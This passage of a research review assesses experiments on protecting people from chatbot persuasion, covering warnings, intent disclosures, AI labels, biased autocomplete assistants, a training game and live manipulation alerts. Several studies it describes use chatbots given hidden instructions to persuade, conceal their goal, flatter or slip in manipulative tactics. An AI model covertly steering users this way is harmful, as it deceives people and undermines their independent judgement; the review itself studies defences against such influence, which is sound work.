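Orchinik and Rand tested a warning of fewer than 60 words, which people read just before a conversation of at least three exchanges. It warned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have other motives. Models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, according to the warning, and may present information selectively and emphasise one side.

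In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged the answers to five questions, four about denser housing and planning rules and one about whether $100 should go to a charity that fights gentrification or one that promotes mixed-use development. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

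The second study covered 15 political issues, including the minimum wage, the death penalty and import limits. Each of the 1,216 participants discussed one issue with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some read the general warning, which reduced persuasion by 3.23 points. Others read the same warning with an extra sentence saying that the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree, or to disagree, with a particular statement. This version reduced persuasion by 3.50 points. The margins of error were about 3.3 and 3.4 points, so the second study alone provides only modest evidence that either warning works.

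The extra sentence made no detectable difference, but the study was too small to rule one out. Its results are compatible with the specific warning being about 3 points better or worse than the general one, a difference as large as the general warning's whole effect. If general warnings do work as well as specific ones, they would be useful against unintended influence, since users usually can't know which way an accidental slant leans.

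Trust in generative AI fell 0.83 points more among warned people than among unwarned people. This difference could be due to chance, and is unlikely to be larger than about 2.4 points. Orchinik and Rand take this result as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them suspicious of AI in general. The evidence is limited, because people can trust AI as much as before and still discount a particular answer, and the researchers did not test whether the warning also made people resist accurate information.

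### How two points become a halving

Orchinik and Rand's main result is that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent. If people would have moved only 4 to 6 points without the warning, an effect of 2 or 3 points halves that change. The first study's outcome was an average of five answers, so a conversation that changed one answer a lot would have moved the average much less.

The estimated reduction also depends on how the results are pooled. Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage reduction for each type of argument in the first study and for each warning on each issue in the second. They then averaged the 32 percentages, giving more weight to those with smaller margins of error. When they pooled the same experiments in points, unwarned people moved 8.42 points and the warning reduced that by 2.06. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a reduction of 24 percent,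 half the headline figure.

Part of the gap probably comes from the weighting. In the second study, each percentage compares groups of only about 27 people, so chance strongly affects it. A percentage looks precise when the unwarned group moved a lot and the warned group moved little, which is also when the reduction looks largest. The average therefore gives the most weight to cases in which chance made the warning look more effective than it was.

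Suppose that on each of two issues, unwarned people would really move 10 points and warned people 7, a reduction of 30 percent. By chance, the small unwarned and warned groups move 14 and 5 points on the first issue, and 6 and 9 on the second. Averaging the points across issues still gives 10 and 7. But the first issue shows a 64 percent reduction and the second a 50 percent increase, and pooling these percentages with nearly 16 times as much weight on the first gives a reduction of 57 percent.

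The headline figure also seems too precise. The warning's effect was three times its standard error when measured in points, but more than eight times when measured as a percentage. If warnings remove a constant share of persuasion, the percentage could be somewhat more precise, but not by that much, because both figures come from the same conversations. Drift in people's answers, however, makes the percentage reduction look smaller than it is. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the warning reduces persuasion, but weaker evidence that it does so by half.

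### Disclosing what a chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, gives a simpler comparison. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot that presented itself as outreach from a campaign. It ran on an OpenAI model and used the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). The researchers chose 60 policies on which conversations in that earlier study had been unusually persuasive, so that there would be an effect to reduce.

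One group saw no notice. A second saw an identity label, a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that the conversation partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. It read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the policy the chatbot would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal. The second and third groups had to wait 10 seconds before they could continue.

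| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Identity label | 13.1 |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 |

The identity label had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The intent disclosure cut the shift by about half, and the estimated effect was protective on all 60 policies.

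After the intent disclosure, people also reported more counarguing, which meant looking for flaws in the arguments, arguing with the chatbot in their heads and thinking of contradicting information. Their average on this measure rose by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, but this result suggests that they will do so, at least privately, once they have a reason. People who saw the disclosure also wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice, so they didn't escape the chatbot by leaving early.

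However, counterarguing may not be why they resisted. The researchers asked about it after measuring attitudes, so people who noticed that their opinion hadn't changed may have concluded that they had argued well. Anger stayed low in every group, which fits Wood and Quinn's view that warnings work more through thought than through resentment.

The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, compared with 1.8 to 3.5 points for Orchinik and Rand's warnings. It stayed on the screen as a banner, whereas their participants read the warning once. It also revealed that the chatbot was concealing its aim, which people may have objected to more than the aim itself. People were also easier to persuade about the policies, so there was more persuasion to prevent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the intention, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment can't show which part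 mattered.

The disclosure also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for them. A deployer therefore has good reason to leave out its purpose or describe it in harmless terms. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. They take as a model the EU rules on political advertising, which don't apply to chatbots but require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how.

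### Why identity labels do so little

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't require them to say what the system has been instructed to do. Users may have a right to know they are dealing with an AI whether or not it protects them, but an identity label seems close to useless as a defence against persuasion.

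One explanation is that the label tells people what they already know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98 to 99 percent of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30 percent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

But labels do little to reduce persuasion, even when people learn something new from them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. Only 31 percent of those without a label guessed that an AI was the author, while almost 95 percent of those with the AI label believed it. The AI label didn't change how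 far the message shifted participants' views, which was 9.74 points on average across the experiment. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8.

Knowing that an AI wrote an argument may give people little reason to reject it. The claim that some countries pay less for the same medicine is just as relevant when a model wrote it. The label's wording may also have made the message more persuasive, since "expert" suggests a reliable source. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages and collected their data in 2024, so a blunter label on a less accurate text might have more effect today.

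Labels seem to work better on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated pictures reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a label saying that a picture is artificial removes the reason to treat it as evidence of a real event, whereas an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

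Some earlier research on text appeared to show that AI labels work, but it measured how persuasive people thought an argument was, which is a poor guide to whether it moved them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot in virtual reality and told them halfway through that it could read their heart rate and pupil size. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved towards its position as much as before. The sample is tiny, and the disclosure always came in the second half, when people may have been tired or bored.

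It is unclear whether people are harder to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people, in which a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought it was human. Tomaino's studies found the reverse for matters of opinion. If the direction of the effect depends on the subject, labelling every chatbot as an AI can't be a reliable defence.

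### Warnings when nobody intends to persuade

When a chatbot's slant is accidental, the nearest equivalent to an intent disclosure would be a statement that it has no instructions to persuade, which might lower people's guard. A law that required disclosures only from intentional persuaders could have a similar effect, because users might take the absence of a notice to mean that an answer is balanced. Intent disclosure is a promising defence against campaigns and hidden instructions if deployers tell the truth, but it doesn't address a slant left by training.

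The general warning is more promising. Much of Orchinik and Rand's text is true of ordinary chatbots, including the parts about confidence, honest mistakes and selective information, but the parts about motives and instructions to manipulate are not. The researchers tested the text as a whole, on models that had been instructed to persuade, so suspicion of a motive may explain most of its effect. Wood and Quinn's comparison of different warnings suggests that a warning doesn't have to mention an intention. But the students in Jones and colleagues' study had read that their AI advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, and it still talked many of them out of correct answers. Warnings also failed to protect people writing with slanted AI suggestions.

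Everyday use also lacks the conditions in which warnings work best. Wood and Quinn's review found that people needed to care about the topic and have the attention to think about it. Someone who asks for a summary of a 1919 strike to finish an essay may not care about the strike or have attention to spare. A user who sees the same notice every day will probably stop reading it. The notice will also usually be a false alarm, whereas in the experiments an attempt to persuade always followed the warning. Wood and Quinn suggest that an ideal warning would also urge people to think carefully about the issue. A chatbot could show such a warning only when a question touches on a contested issue, and ask users to note their current view before reading the answer.

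Testing this on unintended influence would take a large experiment. GPT-4o's default history summaries moved opinions by 0.14 standard deviations. If a warning halved that effect, a simple comparison of warned and unwarned readers would need about 6,400 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference of 0.07. That is twice as many as in Orchinik and Rand's two studies combined, although adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce the number needed.

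The usual warning could even add to the effect of sycophancy, because forewarned people resist by thinking of reasons for what they already believe, and a sycophantic chatbot supplies such reasons. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots almost always argued against the user, so we can learn little from their results about a chatbot that agrees. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot did argue for some policies that people already supported, and they found no evidence that the disclosure's effect depended on prior support. But their disclosure announced an attempt to persuade, and flattery doesn't look like one. A warning about sycophancy would have to tell people to be most careful when the chatbot says they are right.

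## Biased writing suggestions, where warnings failed

An AI writing assistant that favours one side of an issue can shift its users' attitudes towards that side. In the main experiments, warning people about the bias didn't protect them, although warnings do reduce persuasion in conversations with chatbots. This failure matters for unintended persuasion because the assistant influences users while they work on a task, and they don't feel that anyone is arguing with them. However, the researchers biased the assistant on purpose.

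### An assistant that finishes people's sentences

The design comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. For the others, GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever they paused, and they could accept its words with the tab key. The model had hidden instructions to argue that social media was either good or bad for society. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

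That experiment covered one topic and didn't measure attitudes before people wrote. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without AI help, and some saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

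People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. That is about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale, more than the 9.4-point effect of persuasive chatbots in the large British experiments, though the topics and participants differed. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4 to suggest text on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the AI added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This time the researchers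 had measured attitudes weeks earlier. People who saw suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while people who wrote alone did not, so ordinary drift in people's answers can't explain the shift.

About three-quarters of the people who wrote with the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, only 10 percent of people said the suggestions were unbalanced when they matched their existing view, compared with 30 percent when they went against it.

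### What the warning and the debriefing did

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and debriefed others straight after writing. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people to be careful because the AI would be, or had been, biased.

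It is less clear how the warning was worded. Scientific American also describes it as a warning about misinformation, while Science News compares it to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. A warning about mistakes prompts people to check facts, but the sentence about the death penalty is a disputed legal argument, so someone who checks it for errors may find nothing to correct.

The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. If the 1,097 people were divided equally among four groups (writing alone, writing with suggestions, suggestions plus the warning, and suggestions plus the debriefing), each group had about 274 people. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a comparison between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. A warning that halved a half-point shift would remove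 0.25 points, which the experiment would probably have detected. But a warning that reduced the shift by a quarter would remove only about 0.12 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. Since a quarter is the lower of the two estimates for Orchinik and Rand's warnings, the results for writing and conversation may differ less than they seem to.

### Persuading oneself by writing

One explanation for the failure is that people persuade themselves by writing the view down. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this could happen in three ways. People may change their attitude to match what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may read their own essay as evidence of what they think (self-perception). Or the arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily than others (biased scanning). The experiments weren't designed to distinguish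 between these.

There is independent evidence that writing changes attitudes. When psychologists in 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write essays, those who argued against their own view moved towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. But stressing that participants were free to refuse made no difference, although it should have if cognitive dissonance was the cause.

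If people are persuaded by the act of writing, a debriefing would come too late to help. By the time they learn that the AI was biased, they have already put the arguments in their own words and supported them with their own examples. A warning beforehand would help only if it changed what they wrote.

The weaker effect of the static list fits this explanation, but greater exposure to the suggestions, or their better timing, may also account for some of the difference. People read the list once, before they started writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and continued their own sentences.

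Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of the suggested words, which is harder to explain. This group was self-selected, but in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its words, which should have made the group's shift look smaller. They might still have persuaded themselves if the suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words.

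For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who watched replays of themselves writing with an opinionated assistant, and analysed 1,291 writing sessions from 2023. Writers described interrupting their own thinking to decide whether they agreed with a suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, but they could choose only among the ideas the assistant offered.

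In the logged sessions, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it in their essay. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when only the words they wrote themselves were counted. Part of this association must come from the essays influencing the suggestions, because an assistant that continues people's sentences will offer more about loneliness to someone already writing about it. That can't explain all of it, since people whom the researchers had assigned the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone.

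People may forget which ideas were theirs, which would make a late warning harder to act on. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, with or without a chatbot. A week later, the researchers asked them where each idea had come from. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of a correct answer were 95 percent lower than when the person had done both alone. Williams-Ceci and colleagues debriefed people immediately, so forgetting is unlikely to explain their result, but in everyday use a warning might come weeks after the writing.

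### Seeing no attempt to persuade

The warnings may also have failed because people who don't see an attempt to persuade them have nothing to resist. That fits well with how few people noticed the bias. Someone drafting an essay is looking for the next sentence, so a fluent suggestion looks like help. Wood and Quinn's review also found that warnings lost their effect when a task distracted people from thinking about the issue, and writing an essay is demanding.

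But the warning in this experiment told people that the assistant was biased, so those who read it knew to look for bias. If they still failed to notice it, they must have forgotten the warning or not connected it with the suggestions in front of them. They may also have believed the warning but assumed that the bias would affect only other people. It would be most useful to know whether warned people were more likely to call the suggestions biased. If they were, and their attitudes still shifted as much, failing to notice the bias can't be the main problem.

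In the interviews, noticing the slant did sometimes help people push back. One writer with strongly critical views thought the favourable suggestions had an agenda and wrote against them. But this writer already disagreed with the assistant, and someone who mildly agrees with a suggestion has less reason to look for a slant in it.

### A warning that was too weak

The warning may have failed because it was worse than the ones that worked in conversations. Vagueness alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning did about as well as their specific one. But both of their warnings mentioned motives and one-sided information, and a notice that an AI can make mistakes mentions neither.

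A more explicit, more visible warning might not have helped either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A longer version added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both banners made people see the chatbot as less objective and trust it less, but neither clearly changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

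| Banner | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, plus the harm this does | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The figures are differences from people who saw no banner, in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the AI but not how it influences them, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They planned in advance to treat an effect as absent only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and they could do so for just one of these four results. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, only slightly more than people's belief that they were right, which fell by 0.09. The banners may have had small effects on both. Still, the study makes it less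 plausible that a clearer or more prominent notice would have been enough in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

All three explanations could be partly true. To separate them, researchers could give everyone the same one-sided arguments and vary how people meet them. Some would debate with a chatbot that uses the arguments, some would proofread a text that contains them, and some would write an essay while the arguments appear as suggestions. Proofreading exposes people to the arguments inside a task, but doesn't make them write the view themselves. Half of each group would first read Orchinik and Rand's warning. The explanations predict different results:

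| Task | Writing persuades people | People see no persuasion | The original warning was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debating | Warning helps | Warning helps | Warning helps |
| Proofreading | Warning helps | Warning fails | Warning helps |
| Writing | Warning fails | Warning fails | Warning helps |

Under the same assumptions as before, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect whether a warning reduces a half-point shift by a quarter. It should also record whether warned people write less one-sided essays, since that is how a warning could interrupt self-persuasion.

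Another useful test would have people write down their own view before they see any suggestions. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after doing this, so that he knows the idea started with him. If suggestions work by replacing people's own ideas, this habit should protect them better than a warning. It is also promising against unintended influence, because it doesn't depend on anyone having planted a bias.

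### How close this comes to unintended persuasion

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion" and point out that a model could acquire its opinions by accident. The writer's experience would be much the same whether the opinions were accidental or intended. Writing about an issue also guarantees that people engage with it, whereas the chatbot in the eight-week trial of covert persuasion could try to persuade people only when the topic came up.

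But the planted bias was much stronger than an accidental one is likely to be. Independent judges in the 2023 experiment rated 86 percent of GPT-3's full-sentence suggestions as supporting the assigned side. The researchers had to repeat their hidden instruction near the end of each draft, because the model otherwise tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side. Without such instructions, an assistant may be more likely to reinforce a writer's view than to reverse it.

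In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied models with no planted bias. They had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs about political proposals, and had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produce another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 percent of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases. Readers who didn't know which versions were AI-assisted rated the writers of those versions as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

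Warnings also failed in a follow-up with 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One notice said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Williams-Ceci had wondered whether warnings would work better when people see the suggestions. This result is discouraging, although Röttger and colleagues measured what writers accepted, not what they came to believe.

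If people persuade themselves by writing, endorsing an AI's more extreme version of their opinion could gradually make their opinion more extreme. There is no direct evidence of this from ordinary writing assistants yet. Researchers could test it by measuring writers' attitudes before and after they approve the AI's version, and comparing any change with that in people who write alone.

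## Training users and alerting them during a conversation

People can forget a warning, or fail to connect it with what a chatbot is doing. Two alternatives are to teach them more before they use a chatbot and to alert them while it is influencing them. Both have shown some promise in trials with chatbots instructed to persuade or manipulate. But the largest effect came from alerts based on the chatbot's hidden plan, which doesn't exist when the influence is unintended.

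### A game about how models learn

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which the player acts as a language model being trained. The game's three stages follow the usual steps in building a chatbot.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Players choose between several ways to continue a sentence, each shown with its probability, and an error score falls when they choose well. Some examples involve gender stereotypes or manipulative film dialogue, to show that models also learn these from the text.

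In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. The game gives players an example suggesting that New York was once considered a US capital, then asks them for the capital and counts "New York" as the right answer. Players also follow examples to produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give the answers people prefer. Players see two acceptable answers and earn a reward for choosing the higher-ranked one. Refusing a harmful request earns a reward, and so do emotional and personalised appeals. The game is relevant to unintended persuasion because it shows how a model can become persuasive just by learning what people like.

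Fan and colleagues compared 141 players with 133 people who watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked them to give some of an imaginary $100 to Save the Children. The second tried to manipulate them into handing over the money for no particular cause. The third helped them choose a hotel in New York while promoting one as "Featured". The promoted hotels cost a few dollars more than the others but had similar ratings, so choosing one wasn't necessarily a mistake.

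| Task | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the game |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to the charity | 76% | 69% |
| Hand over money for no cause | 32% | 26% |
| Choose the promoted hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three | 59% | 48% |

The researchers found that the game lowered the odds of persuasion by 42 percent, after adjusting for the task and people's backgrounds. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so they can change by more than the share of people persuaded. That share fell from 59 to 48 percent, or by about a fifth.

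This result deserves little weight on its own because the study was small and the evidence is weak. If the game did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large 4.5 percent of the time (p = .045), just under the usual 5 percent threshold. The data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of between 1 and 66 percent. By a rough calculation, one or two more persuaded players would have raised the p-value above the threshold. It was above the threshold in another of the researchers' own models (p = .053), and the difference wasn't clear for any of the three tasks alone. Of the 469 people who started the study, only 274 were included in the analysis. If the game put off different kinds of people than the video did, the two groups may not have been comparable. A trial would need about 620 people to have a good chance of detecting an 11-point difference.

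It is also unclear how the game would work. Players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly than the video group did, but were no more likely to say they notice when AI influences them or can prevent it. Neither their knowledge nor their trust in AI accounted for the game's better result on persuasion. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 4.91 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale after the video and from 5.13 to 4.70 after the game.

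Some evidence also counts against short lessons. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. They suggest that people who feel they understand how a system works may rely on it more.

The hotel task comes closest to unintended persuasion because the chatbot steered people while helping them with something else, although the researchers had told it which hotels to promote. The task also showed the largest difference, at 15 points, but the margin of error was about 20.

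### Learning from AI failures

LLMimic's players learn about a model's weaknesses by imitating one, while people in Komissarov's proposal encounter those weaknesses as users. These users are impressed at first and trust what the AI produces. They become selective about what they trust only after a failure that matters to them.

The evidence is two anecdotes and informal observations, mostly from a 2025 AI-assisted programming course with 57 students. One student let an AI design a whole application, which then produced wrong results during a live demonstration. Afterwards the student designed the structure and used AI only for individual functions. Another student asked an AI for feedback on a statistical method and got praise. After a classmate spotted a basic error, the student started asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

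The course had no comparison group, and Komissarov took no validated measurements of students' trust before and after it. Komissarov also acknowledges a possible bias towards noticing cases that fitted the theory. A proper test would compare how students use AI some time after they experience failures, only hear about them, or get no teaching. Fan and colleagues' experiment doesn't fill this gap, because its comparison group watched a video on a different subject. We therefore can't tell whether acting as a model taught people more than reading the same points would have.

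Both of Komissarov's students changed their habits after clear proof that the AI had failed. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with an unreliable assistant, people also learned to distrust it only when they were told the right answers. A course might therefore help mainly by supplying the feedback that everyday use lacks. That would work for code and statistics, where someone can demonstrate an error, but a slightly slanted answer about tax policy never produces a visible failure.

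The second student's habit of asking what is wrong with an idea looks more useful against unintended influence. It doesn't depend on detecting manipulation, and it gives a chatbot that tends to agree with users less opinion to endorse.

### Labelling manipulation as it happens

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice, not knowing it had instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim. The researchers chose eight belief statements on which people's agreement had shifted a lot in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an earlier experiment with a similar chatbot, so there was probably more persuasion to prevent than usual.

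After the chatbot's third reply, people with DISARM saw a notice in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice also labelled the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, how it might work on the reader, and the hidden aim it might serve. An optional summary, laid out like a nutrition label, showed how many replies had been manipulative and how a better assistant would have behaved.

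This design came out of interviews with 12 people who tried an earlier version. That version kept a detailed list of tactics permanently beside the chat, which people found overwhelming and mostly ignored. They paid more attention to the tags.

People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the alerts, and 3.3 points with them. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both cases.

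Some of these changes were probably regression to the mean, because the system offered people the topics on which their belief and confidence ratings were lowest. If 3 points of each group's shift came from this, the alerts prevented nearly all of the actual persuasion. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the rise in confidence.

Other features of the experiment may have made the alerts look more effective than they are. Participants could have guessed what the researchers expected from an alert that called the chatbot manipulative, and they rated the statement again straight after the conversation. The researchers had also told the chatbot to back off when users resisted, so anyone who pushed back because of an alert may have faced milder manipulation afterwards, whereas a campaign's chatbot could press harder.

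The 78 percent reduction is larger than the 48 percent that Orchinik and Rand reported for a one-off warning, although the chatbots and topics differed. But DISARM also revealed the chatbot's hidden aim, which makes it partly an intent disclosure. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, intent disclosure roughly halved persuasion without any labels on individual messages. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so it is unclear how much naming the tactics added.

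They also classified all 1,927 messages that people with the alerts sent. People showed no resistance in about 40 percent of the messages, disputed what the chatbot had said in 28 percent, and challenged its motives in under 5 percent. Only 21 messages included a request for sources or proof. People who resisted less in writing tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place. Since the average shift was so small, many people must have rejected the advice without saying so.

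### Where DISARM's labels came from

DISARM's interface took its labels from a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, so it didn't have to detect anything. In each plan, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim. The researchers did this to test the alerts separately from the accuracy of a detector. A real user's interface would have no access to such a plan.

The researchers had tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but the model failed. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's agreement with two human judges was between 0.01 and 0.11. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49, so part of the difficulty is that people don't agree on what counts as manipulation.

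A better detector of intentions wouldn't solve the problem of unintended influence, because there is no hidden aim for an alert to reveal. When GPT-4o gives a history summary a faint political tilt, for example, nobody has told it to. DISARM's result therefore shows what accurate alerts can do against a chatbot with a hidden aim, but it is much weaker evidence about a chatbot without one.

### A detector that reads only the conversation

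Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested an interface that works without information about a chatbot's aims. A separate language model checks each reply for five "dark patterns", or manipulative features: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and giving harmful advice. When it detects one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks, names the suspected pattern and prompts the user to reconsider the exchange.

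The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a presentation on social media. The researchers planted a dark pattern in 10 of the chatbot's 28 replies, and participants made a choice after each one. For example, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and gave only one plain sentence to a cheaper hotel with better ratings.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. The control group got no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and people in one of these groups also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups got live alerts. People in one could dismiss the alerts, while people in the other had to answer them in writing before continuing.

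| Help | Choices that followed the chatbot | Planted patterns that people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alerts clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, by 18 percentage points. Half of the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of people who saw these alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the alerts that required a reply to work best. They suggest that writing a reply used up attention people needed to judge the message. However, they didn't measure attention, and the difference between the two kinds of alert could be due to chance.

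The trial doesn't show that live alerts work better than briefings. People with dismissable alerts followed the chatbot 6 points less often than people who read the briefing, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The briefings may also have worked better than the researchers' separate tests suggest. Together, the two briefing groups followed the chatbot 12 points less often than the control group, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The researchers didn't plan that comparison, so a larger trial would have to confirm it.

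None of the defences clearly improved recognition. Four in five people flagged nothing, and all five groups later gave similar ratings of the amount of manipulation. Flagging is a poor measure for people with live alerts, who had little reason to flag what the dog had already pointed out. But people who saw about a dozen alerts also reported no more manipulation than people who saw none, which is odd. They may have doubted the alerts, or the interruptions may have made them think again regardless of the alerts' content. A group that got the same interruptions at random would help to settle this. If random interruptions worked as well, the defence wouldn't need a detector, which would make it much easier to use against unintended influence.

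It is also hard to say how many of the choices resulted from manipulation. Most planted patterns came with a suggestion that people could accept or decline, and a suggestion that follows a compliment may still be a good one. The trial had no group that got the same suggestions without the patterns, so some of the apparent protection could be general reluctance to take the chatbot's advice.

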